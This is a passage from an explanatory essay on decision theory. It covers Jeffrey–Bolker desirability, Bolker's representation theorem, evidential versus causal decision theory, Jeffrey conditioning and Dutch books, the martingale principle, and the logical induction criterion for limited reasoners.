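If its numbers are coherent, the agent would get the same 7 by splitting the swim by water temperature or by which friends come. It can therefore use whichever questions it finds easiest to answer.

The averaging axiom also rules out possible events with probability zero. If the agent preferred A to B but gave B probability zero, the formula would make "A or B" exactly as good as A, but the axiom requires it to be worse. According to Broome, Bolker answers that an agent can leave such events out of its algebra.

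### Bolker's theorem

Bolker proved that if a ranking of the events in a complete atomless algebra satisfies the four axioms, then there are a probability function P and a desirability function V, related by the averaging formula, such that the agent prefers A to B exactly when V(A) is greater than V(B). *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker 1967) presented the result as a foundation for Jeffrey's theory. In *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, Bolker recalls that he first studied averaging hoping to prove theorems about the algebras that appear in quantum mechanics.

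The proof uses the product of probability and desirability, N(A) = P(A)V(A). Unlike desirabilities, these products add up over events that can't happen together. For example, N is 3.8 for swimming without cramp and −1 for swimming with cramp, so it is 2.8 for swimming. Mathematicians call N a signed measure because it adds up as a probability does but can be negative.

For any number x, Bolker then considers xP(A) − N(A), which is the amount by which A's desirability falls short of x, multiplied by A's probability. At x = 7 this weighted shortfall is 1.14 for swimming with cramp and −1.14 for swimming without it. The total for swimming is therefore zero, which means its desirability is 7. In general, an event's desirability is the level x at which its shortfall is zero. Averaging and continuity guarantee some additive measure of shortfall at each level, but the weights could differ between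 levels. Impartiality guarantees that the same P and N work at every level.

### One ranking, many probabilities

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Bolker's numbers are less definite. If P and V represent a ranking, then so do

P'(A) = P(A) × (cV(A) + d)

V'(A) = (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet these conditions:

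- ad − bc > 0, which keeps better events above worse ones.
- cV(T) + d = 1, which gives the certain event probability 1.
- cV(A) + d > 0 for every event A that the agent ranks, which keeps all the probabilities positive.

Bolker also proved that these are the only alternatives. If c is 0, d must be 1, so the probabilities stay the same and only the zero and unit of desirability can change. Any other permitted value of c changes the probabilities too.

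Let A be the event that a candidate gets a job, and let a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1.

| | P | V | P' | V' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: gets the job | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| T: gets it or doesn't | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Not A: doesn't get it | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

The first pair of columns describes a candidate who thinks the chances are even and would be as disappointed by failure as pleased by success. The second pair describes a candidate who is fairly confident and would be mildly pleased by success but very disappointed by failure. Both rank A above T and T above not A. They also rank all more detailed events in the same order, provided that none has an original desirability of −2 or less, which would break the third condition.

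Even the order of the probabilities can change. Suppose one way of getting the job has probability 0.3 and desirability 1, and one way of missing it has probability 0.4 and desirability −1. The new probabilities are 0.45 and 0.2, so the less likely event becomes the more likely one. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, explain that such reversals must occur, because two probability functions on this kind of algebra are identical if they rank all events in the same order. Only events exactly as good as T are certain to keep their probabilities.

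An observer who knows only the ranking therefore can't tell how much of it comes from what the agent believes and how much from what it wants. The agent may still have definite beliefs, and asking whether success is more likely than failure would distinguish the two candidates. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, thinks it is a mistake to try to derive the laws of rational belief from those of rational desire. His theorem takes the agent's judgements of relative probability as a second input, which makes the probabilities unique and leaves only the zero and unit of desirability open.

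The probabilities are also unique if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because any c other than 0 would then make some probability negative. Most theories forbid such utilities because an agent could combine them into a gamble of infinite value. The St. Petersburg game, for example, offers a half chance of 2, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8 and so on, and each prize adds 1 to the expected value. Jeffrey's agent doesn't have to consider this gamble, because nobody can attach artificial chances to events in his framework. But Broome could not find an intuitive description of what makes a preference ranking unbounded in both directions, so this condition is hard to check in practice.

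### What the agent has to rank

Bolker and Jeffrey explained why preferences don't determine unique probabilities in their framework by pointing out that other theories start with more preferences. Savage divides a decision problem into states, which are features of the world outside the agent's control, and outcomes, which are what the agent cares about. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state, and the agent must rank every such function, including ones it believes to be impossible. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Broome uses a milder example, a coin toss that determines tomorrow's weather.

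| | Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Savage | Jeffrey–Bolker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent ranks | lotteries over outcomes | all functions from states to outcomes | events |
| Probabilities | part of each lottery | derived from preferences, unique | derived from preferences, usually not unique |
| Utility or desirability | unique up to zero and unit | unique up to zero and unit | unique up to the choice of a, b, c and d |

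In Jeffrey's theory the agent combines events only by "or", and each event keeps the probability the agent already gives it. Averaging is therefore much weaker than the independence axiom, which applies to mixtures in any proportions. Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that it needs no invented gambles. This advantage over Savage has shrunk, because later theorists have obtained similar results with fewer artificial acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* cites a 2018 theorem by Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu that needs only two acts with the same outcome in every state.

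Savage knew that nobody can describe outcomes in full, so he distinguished the "grand world", in which outcomes specify everything the agent cares about, from "small worlds", which are simplified descriptions for a particular decision. His theory requires that the value of an outcome not depend on the state and that the probability of a state not depend on the act. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, shows how easily a small world can violate these requirements. Someone deciding whether to buy health insurance might list good and poor health as the states and various incomes as the outcomes. But a given income may be worth more or less to a sick person than to a healthy one, and an insured person may take less care of their health. To meet both requirements, the buyer would have to add details such as family support, public services and genetic risks until the problem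 became unmanageable. In Jeffrey's theory, the buyer can value "low income and poor health" directly and can give poor health a different probability depending on whether they buy the insurance.

A reader of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* objected that Jeffrey's framework is a poor match for how people think. When judging an action, the reader considers what might happen, how likely each result is and how good it would be. Demski replied that Savage's outcomes are very hard to imagine because they have to include everything the agent cares about. Small worlds are easier, but the agent then needs ways to extend a world that turns out to be too small and to keep different worlds consistent. Demski thinks a theory that adds these will look very much like Jeffrey's. The reply seems right about theory, but it doesn't refute the reader's introspection, since the averaging formula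 also works through possible results and their likelihoods.

### The evidential objection

In Jeffrey's theory, unlike Savage's, the agent has beliefs about its own acts, so "I buy insurance" is an event with a probability and a desirability. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that probabilities for one's own acts make no sense, while Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz defended them as meaningful and often necessary for deliberation.

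Jeffrey advised agents to choose the act with the highest desirability. This rule is called evidential decision theory, because it evaluates an act partly by what the act is evidence for. Broome illustrates the trouble with a pair of self-interested twins who choose separately whether to act nice or nasty. If both act nice, each gets 5, and if both act nasty, each gets 1. If only one acts nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets nothing. The twins think alike, so suppose each gives probability 0.9 to the other making the same choice. Then

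V(nice) = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5

V(nasty) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6

and the rule recommends acting nice. But neither twin's choice affects the other's, and each twin does better by acting nasty whatever the other does. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, acting nice is auspicious but not efficacious: it is a sign of a good result but doesn't help to bring one about. Causal decision theory uses probabilities that reflect only what an act would cause. If a twin thinks the other will act nice with probability p regardless, then acting nice is worth 5p and acting nasty is worth 7p + (1 − p), or 6p + 1, which is always more.

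Broome grants that the objection may succeed against Jeffrey's theory as a guide to decisions, but he thinks it does not undermine the theory as an account of value. A twin who learned that they would act nice would have good reason to be pleased, because the other twin would probably act nice too.

In *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, Joyce defends Jeffrey's framework even though he is a causal decision theorist and acknowledges both this objection and the one about non-unique probabilities. His 1999 work argues that evidential and causal decision theory share one theory of value and differ in how they suppose that an act is performed. An evidential theorist supposes it as if learning that it is true, which changes the probability of everything correlated with the act. A causal theorist supposes it as if bringing it about, which changes only the probability of what the act would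 affect. Joyce generalizes Bolker's theorem to cover beliefs and preferences under a supposition, and either theory follows from adding the matching constraint on the agent's beliefs.

Joyce prefers Bolker's theorem as a starting point because it doesn't depend on options that a reasonable agent would consider impossible. An alternative by Peter Fishburn assumes that some act could make an agent indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life within five minutes and a thousand years of peace and prosperity. But an agent that is certain to perform one act gives all the others probability zero, and in Jeffrey's theory it then can't judge which of them is second best. Joyce changes the theory to allow suppositions with probability zero, which makes the comparison possible.

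The framework therefore doesn't force an agent to accept evidential decision theory. But a causal decision theorist also needs to know how probable other events would be if the agent brought A about, which P and V don't specify. On that view, coherent desirabilities are enough to evaluate news but not to choose an act.

### Whether a utility function remains

If an agent can distinguish only finitely many events, the Jeffrey–Bolker approach doesn't remove the utility function. The agent can form the longest consistent conjunctions of its propositions and their negations. These conjunctions serve as worlds, their desirabilities are a utility function, and the averaging formula gives the value of everything else. The approach doesn't automatically save memory either. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers a robot with fifty logically independent propositions, which yield 2^50 longest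 conjunctions, more than a quadrillion. Without simplifying assumptions, the robot must store a probability and a utility for each. Bolker's theorem doesn't cover finite algebras, because they are not atomless, but Demski points out that Zoltan Domotor's *Axiomatization of Jeffrey Utilities* extends the theory considerably beyond atomless algebras.

An atomless algebra contains no worlds, but mathematicians can construct them from its events. An ultrafilter, which is a consistent assignment of true or false to every event, acts as a point, and each event corresponds to the set of points where it is true. Under Bolker's axioms, N adds up over disjoint events and is zero wherever the probability is zero, so by the Radon–Nikodym theorem there is a function u on the points such that V(A) is the probability-weighted average of u over A. Bolker makes the same observation about events that are already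 sets of points, where P and N together determine u.

Roughly, u is the limit that desirability approaches as the description gets longer. In the swimming example, V is 7 for "I swim" and 10 for "I swim without cramp", and it changes again as the agent adds the weather, the company and the journey home. If a single infinite list of questions is enough to describe every event, these values converge except on a set of points with probability zero.

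So every exactly coherent agent of Bolker's kind has a utility function u, and Demski's alternative can't differ from standard theory by describing agents without one. But u has a much smaller role than the utility function in reductive utility. Its inputs are complete sets of answers to the agent's own questions, not arrangements of particles. The agent's preferences don't determine u at any particular point, because each point has probability zero and changing u there changes no desirability. Different choices of a, b, c and d also give different functions. And u may be uncomputable even if a program can compute V for every finite description, as in the button example.

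### Infinite sums

Demski answered Kosoy's random program by saying that a theory based on events can do without countable additivity. The averaging formula doesn't need countable additivity because it involves only two parts at a time. A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* proposes skipping Bolker's theorem and taking that formula as an axiom, together with the three ordinary rules of probability. An agent that satisfies only those rules need not be countably additive.

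Bolker's axioms do require countable additivity. Let E be the smallest event that covers "the parcel arrives within n days" for every n. Suppose the probability of arrival within n days rises towards 0.5 as n grows, but the agent gives E probability 0.6. Let L be the event that E is true but the parcel doesn't arrive within n days. As n grows, L shrinks to nothing, because E is the smallest such event, but its probability approaches 0.1. Suppose L has desirability 10 for every n, and let C be an event that excludes E, with probability 0.1 and desirability 0. As n grows, "C or L" shrinks to C, so continuity requires its desirability to approach 0. But by the averaging formula it approaches (0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 10)/0.2 = 5. To satisfy continuity, the agent must give E probability 0.5, as countable additivity requires.

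There is an odd way around this. The axioms don't require "the parcel arrives eventually" to be the *smallest* event that covers all the numbered days, so the agent can treat it as possible that the parcel arrives eventually but not on any numbered day. No finite set of facts about particular days contradicts this. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* similarly describes how an agent that procrastinates forever can coherently believe that it will stop, much as mathematicians can consistently add infinitely large "nonstandard" numbers to arithmetic. The same applies to the agent that is certain Kosoy's machine will eventually press its button. The numbered days account for a probability of only Ω, so Bolker's axioms can accommodate the agent's certainty only by assigning the remaining 1 − Ω to a press on no numbered day, which can't happen.

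The complete algebra also causes a problem for an agent that thinks in sentences. A language has only countably many sentences, but a complete atomless algebra has uncountably many events, so most events have no sentence. Joyce defends completeness and atomlessness as requirements of extendibility, which means that an agent need not have a full ranking as long as its preferences can be extended to one that satisfies the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this idea to Jeffrey and reports that most decision theorists accept it for preferences. Extendibility makes the axioms far less demanding, but a limited agent still can't always tell whether it meets them, because it may give positive probability to a mathematical statement that is later disproved.

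## How expectations may change over time

Bolker's axioms constrain an agent's preferences at a single moment, but not how its beliefs and desires should change over time. The standard theory adds a fixed prior, meaning the probabilities the agent holds before it has any evidence, and a fixed utility function. Evidence changes the probabilities in a prescribed way, and the new expected values are calculated from the updated probabilities and the same utilities. An agent without a fixed prior and utility function needs another way to tell a reasonable change of mind from an arbitrary one.

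### Conditionalization

The prescribed way to update expectations is conditionalization. If an agent learns only that E is true, its new probability for any event A should be its old probability for A given E, which is P(A and E)/P(E).

Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 0.5 chance of dark clouds tomorrow morning, and a 0.8 chance of rain if the clouds are dark. On seeing dark clouds, the farmer should therefore move to 0.8 for rain, but plans to move to 0.6 instead. The philosopher David Lewis found a way to exploit such plans, which Paul Teller first reported in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the bets in general form. With the farmer's numbers, the bookie sells these three today:

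| | Price | Pays |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 0.40 | 1 if the clouds are dark and it rains |
| Bet 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 if the clouds are not dark |
| Bet 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 if the clouds are dark |

Each price is fair by the farmer's present probabilities, and the prices total 0.90. If the clouds are not dark, the farmer collects 0.80 on the second bet and loses 0.10 overall. If they are dark, the third bet pays 0.20, and the first now depends only on whether it rains, so the farmer values it at 0.60. The bookie buys it back at that price. The farmer has again collected 0.80 and lost 0.10, whether or not it rains. If the farmer instead planned to move above 0.8, the bookie would take the other side of every bet. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that nobody can exploit an agent in this way if it always conditionalizes.

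The bookie must know about the 0.6 in advance, because it determines the size of the third bet and which side of all three to take. If the farmer unexpectedly moves to 0.9, buying back the ticket leaves the bookie 0.20 worse off, and not buying it back is a gamble on the weather. According to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, an agent that has learned something can choose its new probabilities however it likes without exposing itself to a Dutch book, but it does expose itself if it follows a deviant rule that it specified beforehand. The agent doesn't have to be certain of following the rule, since a definite probability of deviating in a particular way can be enough for the bookie to add a side bet on whether the agent follows through. But an agent need not have any such probability, so the argument only counts against planned departures from conditionalization.

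### Probabilities without certainties

Jeffrey's radical probabilism makes use of this gap. It holds that probabilities need not be based on anything the agent is certain of, and that conditionalization is only one of many legitimate ways to change one's mind. Conditionalizing on E gives E a probability of 1, and further conditionalizing can't lower it. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey doubts that experience usually supplies a suitable E. In an example he borrows, a listener plays a recording of Shakespeare read by either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. The listener thinks the two equally likely at first, then hears the voice and becomes 90 percent sure that it is Gielgud. Something about the sound justified the change, but the listener can't describe it in a sentence and wouldn't recognize a correct description written by someone else.

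A defender of conditionalization can reply that an agent is always certain of some signal, even if only a pattern of nerve impulses or a camera's output. The agent could conditionalize on that signal, but it would need probabilities in advance for every possible signal under every hypothesis, including all the ways the signal might mislead. The reply also doesn't cover a mathematician who changes their mind by thinking longer, since they receive no new signal. This case persuaded Demski, who says he would otherwise have had little interest in Jeffrey's view.

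### A cloth by candlelight

For uncertain evidence, Jeffrey proposed a rule that generalizes conditionalization. Take events E1, E2 and so on, exactly one of which is true, and suppose that experience changes their probabilities from P(E1), P(E2), … to Q(E1), Q(E2), …. The new probability of any event A is then

Q(A) = Q(E1)P(A|E1) + Q(E2)P(A|E2) + …

This is a weighted average of the results of conditionalizing on each possibility. If one possibility gets probability 1, the rule is just conditionalization.

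Jeffrey's own illustration is a cloth seen by candlelight. Suppose a shopkeeper gives probability 0.3 to the cloth's being green, and a glimpse of it raises this to 0.7. A customer will buy the cloth with probability 0.8 if it is green and 0.2 if it isn't. The glimpse raises the probability of a sale from 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. If a sale is worth 10 units and no sale is worth nothing, the expected value rises from 3.8 to 6.2. The shopkeeper can also calculate this directly from the expected values of a green cloth, which is 8, and a cloth of any other colour, which is 2, since 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2. The shopkeeper doesn't need to list worlds or find a sentence describing exactly what the shopkeeper saw.

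The calculation assumes that the glimpse doesn't change the 0.8 and the 0.2, a condition called rigidity. If the candle also showed a stain, a sale would become less likely whatever the colour, and the rule would give the wrong answer. Jeffrey didn't think rationality required rigidity. Brad Armendt showed in 1980 that a bookie can exploit anyone who adopts a conflicting rule in advance, but here too an unplanned departure from the rule can't be exploited this way. *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* (Skyrms 2006) describes a case where the rule is compulsory. Suppose the shopkeeper will eventually see the cloth in daylight, and until then learns only about its colour. The probability of a sale must then end at 0.8 or 0.2. To avoid a sure loss, the shopkeeper's probabilities by candlelight have to be a weighted average of the two possible final sets of probabilities, which is what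 Jeffrey's rule gives.

In a finite problem, any change of mind fits the rule if the possibilities are specific enough. As Jeffrey remarks, using the most specific ones amounts to starting over from scratch, so the rule only helps when a few broad possibilities will do. Choosing them can be difficult. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* discusses an objection by the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg. Suppose the shopkeeper later learns that the candle makes every cloth look green. The probability of green should fall back from 0.7. But if the lighting and the colour were independent before the glimpse, and the shopkeeper applied the rule to "green" and "not green", the lighting and the colour are still independent afterwards, so learning about the lighting can't change the probability of green. The shopkeeper could have avoided this by including the lighting among the possibilities from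 the start, but nothing in the rule shows that this is necessary.

### Virtual evidence

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed Bayesian networks, treated uncertain evidence differently in 1988. In his method, virtual evidence, the agent multiplies its odds by a ratio that represents how strongly an experience favours one hypothesis over another, without needing a sentence that describes the experience. The shopkeeper's odds on green went from 3:7 to 7:3, so the glimpse favoured green by 49 to 9.

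Both methods describe the shopkeeper's one glimpse equally well, but they can give different answers when someone reports a number without saying what it means. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) considers a disease that affects 1 percent of people and a test result that is only 80 percent certain to be positive. Suppose the test is positive for 90 percent of people with the disease and 5 percent of people without it. Jeffrey's rule treats 80 percent as the final probability of a positive result, which makes the probability of disease 12 percent. Pearl's method treats 80:20 as the strength of the evidence. Because positive results are rare to begin with, this evidence makes a positive result only about 20 percent likely, and the probability of disease is about 3 percent. Either figure can be right, depending on whether the 80 percent already allows for how rare positive results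 are, so a doctor has to know which is meant.

The result of Jeffrey's rule can depend on the order of the evidence. If one glimpse sets the probability of green at 0.7 and a second sets it at 0.4, the final probability is 0.4, but it would be 0.7 if the glimpses came in the opposite order. Virtual evidence uses likelihood ratios, which give the same result in any order. It is therefore better for combining independent reports, while Jeffrey's rule suits an agent whose latest judgement already takes everything into account.

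### Today's expectation of tomorrow

An agent that doesn't plan its changes of mind still has expectations about them. Suppose its price for a ticket on rain is 0.5 today, but it expects tomorrow's price to be 0.4 on average. A bookie sells the agent the ticket for 0.5 and buys from it, for 0.4, a contract that pays tomorrow's price of the ticket. Tomorrow the agent pays that price on the contract, and the bookie pays the same amount to buy back the ticket. These two payments cancel, so the agent loses 0.1 whatever tomorrow's price is.

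To rule this out, today's probability must equal today's expectation of tomorrow's:

P_today(A) = E_today[P_tomorrow(A)]

Mathematicians call a sequence of numbers with this property a martingale. The bookie only needs to know the agent's current prices, including its price for the contract on tomorrow's price, and not how the agent will change its mind.

The shopkeeper's move to 0.7 is therefore acceptable only if the probability could also have fallen. Suppose that, before lighting the candle, the shopkeeper expected to reach 0.7 with probability 1/4 and otherwise to fall to 1/6. The average is 0.3, as it should be. The expected value of the sale would become 6.2 in the first case and 3 in the second, which average to 3.8. A shopkeeper who was sure that the candle would raise the probability to 0.7 should have been at 0.7 already.

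Skyrms derives the principle from a market in which the assets can be anything, including "pigs and chickens". Suppose an orange will cost $1 tomorrow, and an apple will cost either $1 or $2. If an apple costs $1 today and an orange costs $3, a trader can sell an orange for delivery tomorrow, buy two apples and keep a dollar. Tomorrow an apple will cost at least as much as an orange, so the trader can exchange one apple for the orange they owe and is certain to profit. To prevent this, today's prices must be a mixture of tomorrow's possible prices, up to a common scale. The argument uses no probabilities and requires only that there will be prices tomorrow, even if nobody ever finds out what an apple is really worth.

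The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle of reflection is stricter. An agent's probability for A today, given that its probability for A tomorrow will be r, should be r. Averaging over the possible values of r gives the martingale principle. Huttegger (2017), in *Radical Probabilism*, uses the two principles to judge whether an agent has learned consistently, even when no observation sentence expresses what it learned. Logical inductors satisfy an approximate version of the martingale principle.

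### Changes an agent should not trust

Reflection has convincing counterexamples. William Talbott imagines someone who had spaghetti last night and eats it about one night in ten. In a year they will have forgotten that dinner, and their probability that it was spaghetti will be 0.1, which it obviously isn't now. Christopher Hitchcock points out that a bookie who exploits this person has to remember the original bets, which the person will have forgotten too, so the loss depends on the bookie's better memory. But David Christensen's example involves no forgetting. Someone has taken a drug whose only effect will be to convince them, in an hour, that they can fly. A bookie who knows no more than they do can profit from the predictable change, yet they shouldn't believe now that they can fly.

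Rachael Briggs concludes that bets against people who violate reflection may expose only justified self-doubt, while bets against people who plan to violate conditionalization expose incoherence. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* (2012) finds that her test for telling the two apart misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. Without a satisfactory test, it argues, philosophers should reject every Dutch book that relies on bets at different times, including Lewis's. This seems too drastic, because the farmer's plan conflicts with the farmer's present conditional probabilities, whereas the person who took the drug has no such conflict today. But the counterexamples restrict the martingale principle to changes that the agent regards as learning. *Generalized Learning and Conditional Expectation* also cites arguments for the principle that don't rely on betting, based on the value of information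 and on expected accuracy.

### Swings that never end

Suppose an agent's price for a ticket keeps falling to 0.4 and rising to 0.6 forever. A bettor who buys at 0.4 and sells at 0.6 gains 0.2 in each cycle, so the total gain grows without limit. The bettor doesn't need to know when the next swing will come, but risks losing up to 0.4 on the last ticket bought if the price never recovers. A Dutch book in de Finetti's sense guarantees a profit, so this isn't one. The agent's prices fail only a broader standard, adopted by logical induction, that no bettor with limited losses should be able to make unlimited gains.

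Under the traditional standard, the argument uses the martingale principle. If the price is 0.4, the agent can give at most a 2/3 chance that it will ever reach 0.6, because otherwise its expected future price would exceed 0.4. By the same reasoning, a price of 0.6 has at most a 2/3 chance of ever falling to 0.4. The probability of a full cycle is therefore at most 4/9, and that of ten cycles in a row is at most about 0.0003. An agent whose probabilities are countably additive must be certain that its prices will eventually settle. According to Skyrms, countable additivity follows if bettors may place infinitely many bets at once. He adds that Sandy Zabell recovered a version of the result for bettors who place only finitely many bets at each time, which is closer to de Finetti's approach.

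An agent can be certain that its beliefs will settle even though they never do. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent is sure that it is biased and thinks the chance of heads is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. The agent conditionalizes on every toss, so it satisfies the martingale principle exactly. Whenever heads and tails are level, its probability for the 2/3 hypothesis returns to 1/2, and the next toss moves it to 2/3 or 1/3. With a fair coin, this almost surely happens infinitely often. The bettor who buys low and sells high can therefore profit forever from an agent that no traditional bookie can exploit. The broader standard is more demanding than conditionalization because it requires an agent's beliefs to settle even when all of its hypotheses are false.

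These bets penalize an agent for changing its mind badly, but an agent that never changes any of its probabilities satisfies the martingale principle and has nothing to settle. Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, shows why it matters whether evidence eventually becomes certain. A sceptic bets separately against two forecasters, starting each game with 1 unit of money and never going into debt. If everyone sees the outcomes, the sceptic can make unlimited gains against at least one forecaster unless their forecasts converge. If no outcome ever becomes certain, the forecasters can disagree forever without changing their forecasts, and the sceptic gains nothing because every ticket sells for what it cost. Vovk restores the result by assuming that the forecasters come to agree about each finite series of outcomes, and proves that they then come to agree about the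 infinite future as a whole.

### Changes of value

Desirabilities can change because beliefs do, as when the shopkeeper's expected value rises from 3.8 to 6.2. The martingale principle does not apply to each desirability separately. Suppose tomorrow's forecast is equally likely to be warm or cold. After a warm forecast, an agent will swim with probability 0.9, and swimming will have desirability 10. After a cold one, it will swim with probability 0.1, and swimming will have desirability 0. Today the probability of swimming is 0.5, and its desirability is (0.45 × 10 + 0.05 × 0)/0.5 = 9. But tomorrow's desirability will be 10 or 0, which average only 5. This is consistent because, if the agent swims, the forecast was probably warm. Today's value of Bolker's N, which is probability times desirability, must equal its expected value tomorrow. Here N is 4.5 today and will be 9 or 0 tomorrow. The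 same principle applies to the desirability of the certain event, which is how well the agent expects things to go overall.

An agent can also change its mind about what matters. Suppose it knows that a colony of insects is thriving and wonders how good that is. If it thinks reflection is equally likely to lead it to a value of 10 or 0, it should assign a value of 5 today, and if it were sure of ending at 10, it should assign 10 now. No event will ever reveal the true value, so nobody can settle a bet on it as they could a bet on rain. Skyrms's market argument still applies, because it depends only on tomorrow's prices.

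However, the agent's desirabilities must be measured on the same scale on both days. If an agent doubles all its desirabilities overnight, it ranks every event as before, but its expectations no longer match. The principle therefore has no content until something fixes the zero and the unit of the scale, such as two outcomes that each keep the same desirability from one day to the next. As with the job candidate's ranking, an observer who sees only the ranking change may be unable to tell whether the agent's beliefs or its values have changed.

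A predictable change of taste is like the drug. Someone who would pay 5 euros for a painting today, but knows they will sell it for 3 tomorrow, can lose 2 euros to a dealer. That doesn't show that the painting is worth only 3 euros to them now, unless they regard tomorrow's taste as better informed. Demski answers that an agent's values depend on its trust in the reasoning that refines them, and that this trust need not extend to a pill that rewrites its beliefs. He concedes that this distinction is an interpretation and doesn't follow from the axioms. Two agents may have the same expectations about tomorrow's prices, one because it expects an argument to change its values and the other because it expects an advertisement to do so. A bookie would make the same offers to both.

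## Approximate coherence for limited reasoners: logical induction

An exactly coherent agent can't be unsure of any mathematical statement that can be proved or refuted, even if nobody has done so yet. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from "1 + 1 = 2", because a logical truth follows from anything. A coherent agent must consider a statement at least as probable as anything that implies it, so it must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the agent must give it probability 0. Either way, it can't assign the claim a probability of 0.1, as most people would without a computer.

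A bookie can exploit a price of 0.1 just by calculating the digit. The philosophers Ian Hacking (1967) and Ellery Eells (1990) therefore called for a weaker standard that limited reasoners could meet. Logical induction provides one by considering only bookies whose computing power is also limited.

### Prices, proofs and traders

Each day, a slow but reliable process adds to a list of proved sentences. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The agent also sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence each day and must buy or sell shares at that price. A share is worth 1 if its sentence is true and 0 if it is false. P_n(φ) is the price of the sentence φ on day n.

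The bookies are computer programs called traders. On day n a trader issues an order, such as "buy three shares of this sentence and sell two of that one". The quantities can depend on the prices up to and including that day's. The trader must compute its order in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰. Computer scientists call this polynomial time and use it as a rough standard of efficiency. A trader can run for longer each day, but not long enough to try all 2^n ways of assigning true and false to n sentences.

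The quantities in an order must also vary continuously with the prices, because sentences can be about their own prices. Logicians can construct a sentence that is true exactly when its price today is below 0.5. A trader that bought a share at any price below 0.5 and sold one at any other price would profit whatever price the agent chose. Continuity rules this trader out, because between a price at which a trader buys and a price at which it sells, there must be one at which it does nothing. With one such sentence for each day, the agent's prices for them approach 0.5, and no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side of 0.5 they will fall on.

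### What counts as exploitation

In this theory a world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it is consistent with the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence on that day's list true. Many plausible worlds contain contradictions that nobody has found yet, such as the 87,653rd digit of π being both a 7 and a 3.

A trader's cash and shares have a value in each world that is plausible on a given day. The trader exploits the agent if these values, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound, so that its possible losses are bounded and its possible gains are not. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the agent, and an agent that meets it is a logical inductor.

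Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. On day 9, the trader's nine shares are still worthless in some plausible worlds, where it has lost 4.50. From day 10 on, each share is worth 1 in every plausible world, so the trader is ahead by 0.50 for every day it has traded. It never risks more than 4.50 and its gains grow without bound, so it exploits the agent.

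The criterion allows any finite amount of error. A trader whose program happens to include the 87,653rd digit of π can take money from the agent for a while, but not without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor would remain one even if someone replaced all its prices on day 23 with zeros.

In another respect the criterion is stricter than de Finetti's, because the trader's gains only have to be possible. Suppose the price of a sentence falls towards 0 although nobody can ever refute it. A trader spends 50 cents on one share when the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. It never spends more than $1 in total, but in the plausible worlds where the sentence is true, the value of its shares grows without limit. It therefore exploits the agent even if no share ever pays out. De Finetti's agent could give such a sentence probability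 0 without facing a sure loss.

### An algorithm for the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion. It begins with a list of all efficient traders. No general method can determine which programs are efficient, so the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial time limit. If a program overruns its limit, it makes no trade that day.

Next, the algorithm gives each trader a budget. If a trader's budget is 5, the algorithm scales down any order that could put the trader more than 5 in debt in some plausible world. A trader that has lost its whole budget in some plausible world can't trade again. Nobody knows in advance what budget a successful trader will need, so each trader appears on the list once for each whole-number budget.

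The algorithm then merges all the traders into one imaginary trading firm. The k-th trader joins on day k, and its version with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b). These weights limit the firm's total losses to 2. If any trader on the list could make unlimited gains, the firm would exploit the agent too, because it would receive a fixed fraction of those gains. So if the firm can't exploit the agent, no efficient trader can.

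The last step is to find prices at which the firm can't profit. A rule can raise each sentence's price by the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or lower it by the number the firm would sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. This rule is continuous because the firm's orders change continuously with prices. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that the rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that already cost 1 and sells only shares that cost 0, and neither kind of trade can make a profit.

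For example, suppose that at price p one trader would buy 3 × (0.8 − p) shares of a sentence and another would buy 0.2 − p, where a negative number means selling. Together they would buy 2.6 − 4p shares, which is zero at a price of 0.65. This price is closer to 0.8 than to 0.2 because the first trader's demand changes three times as much with price.

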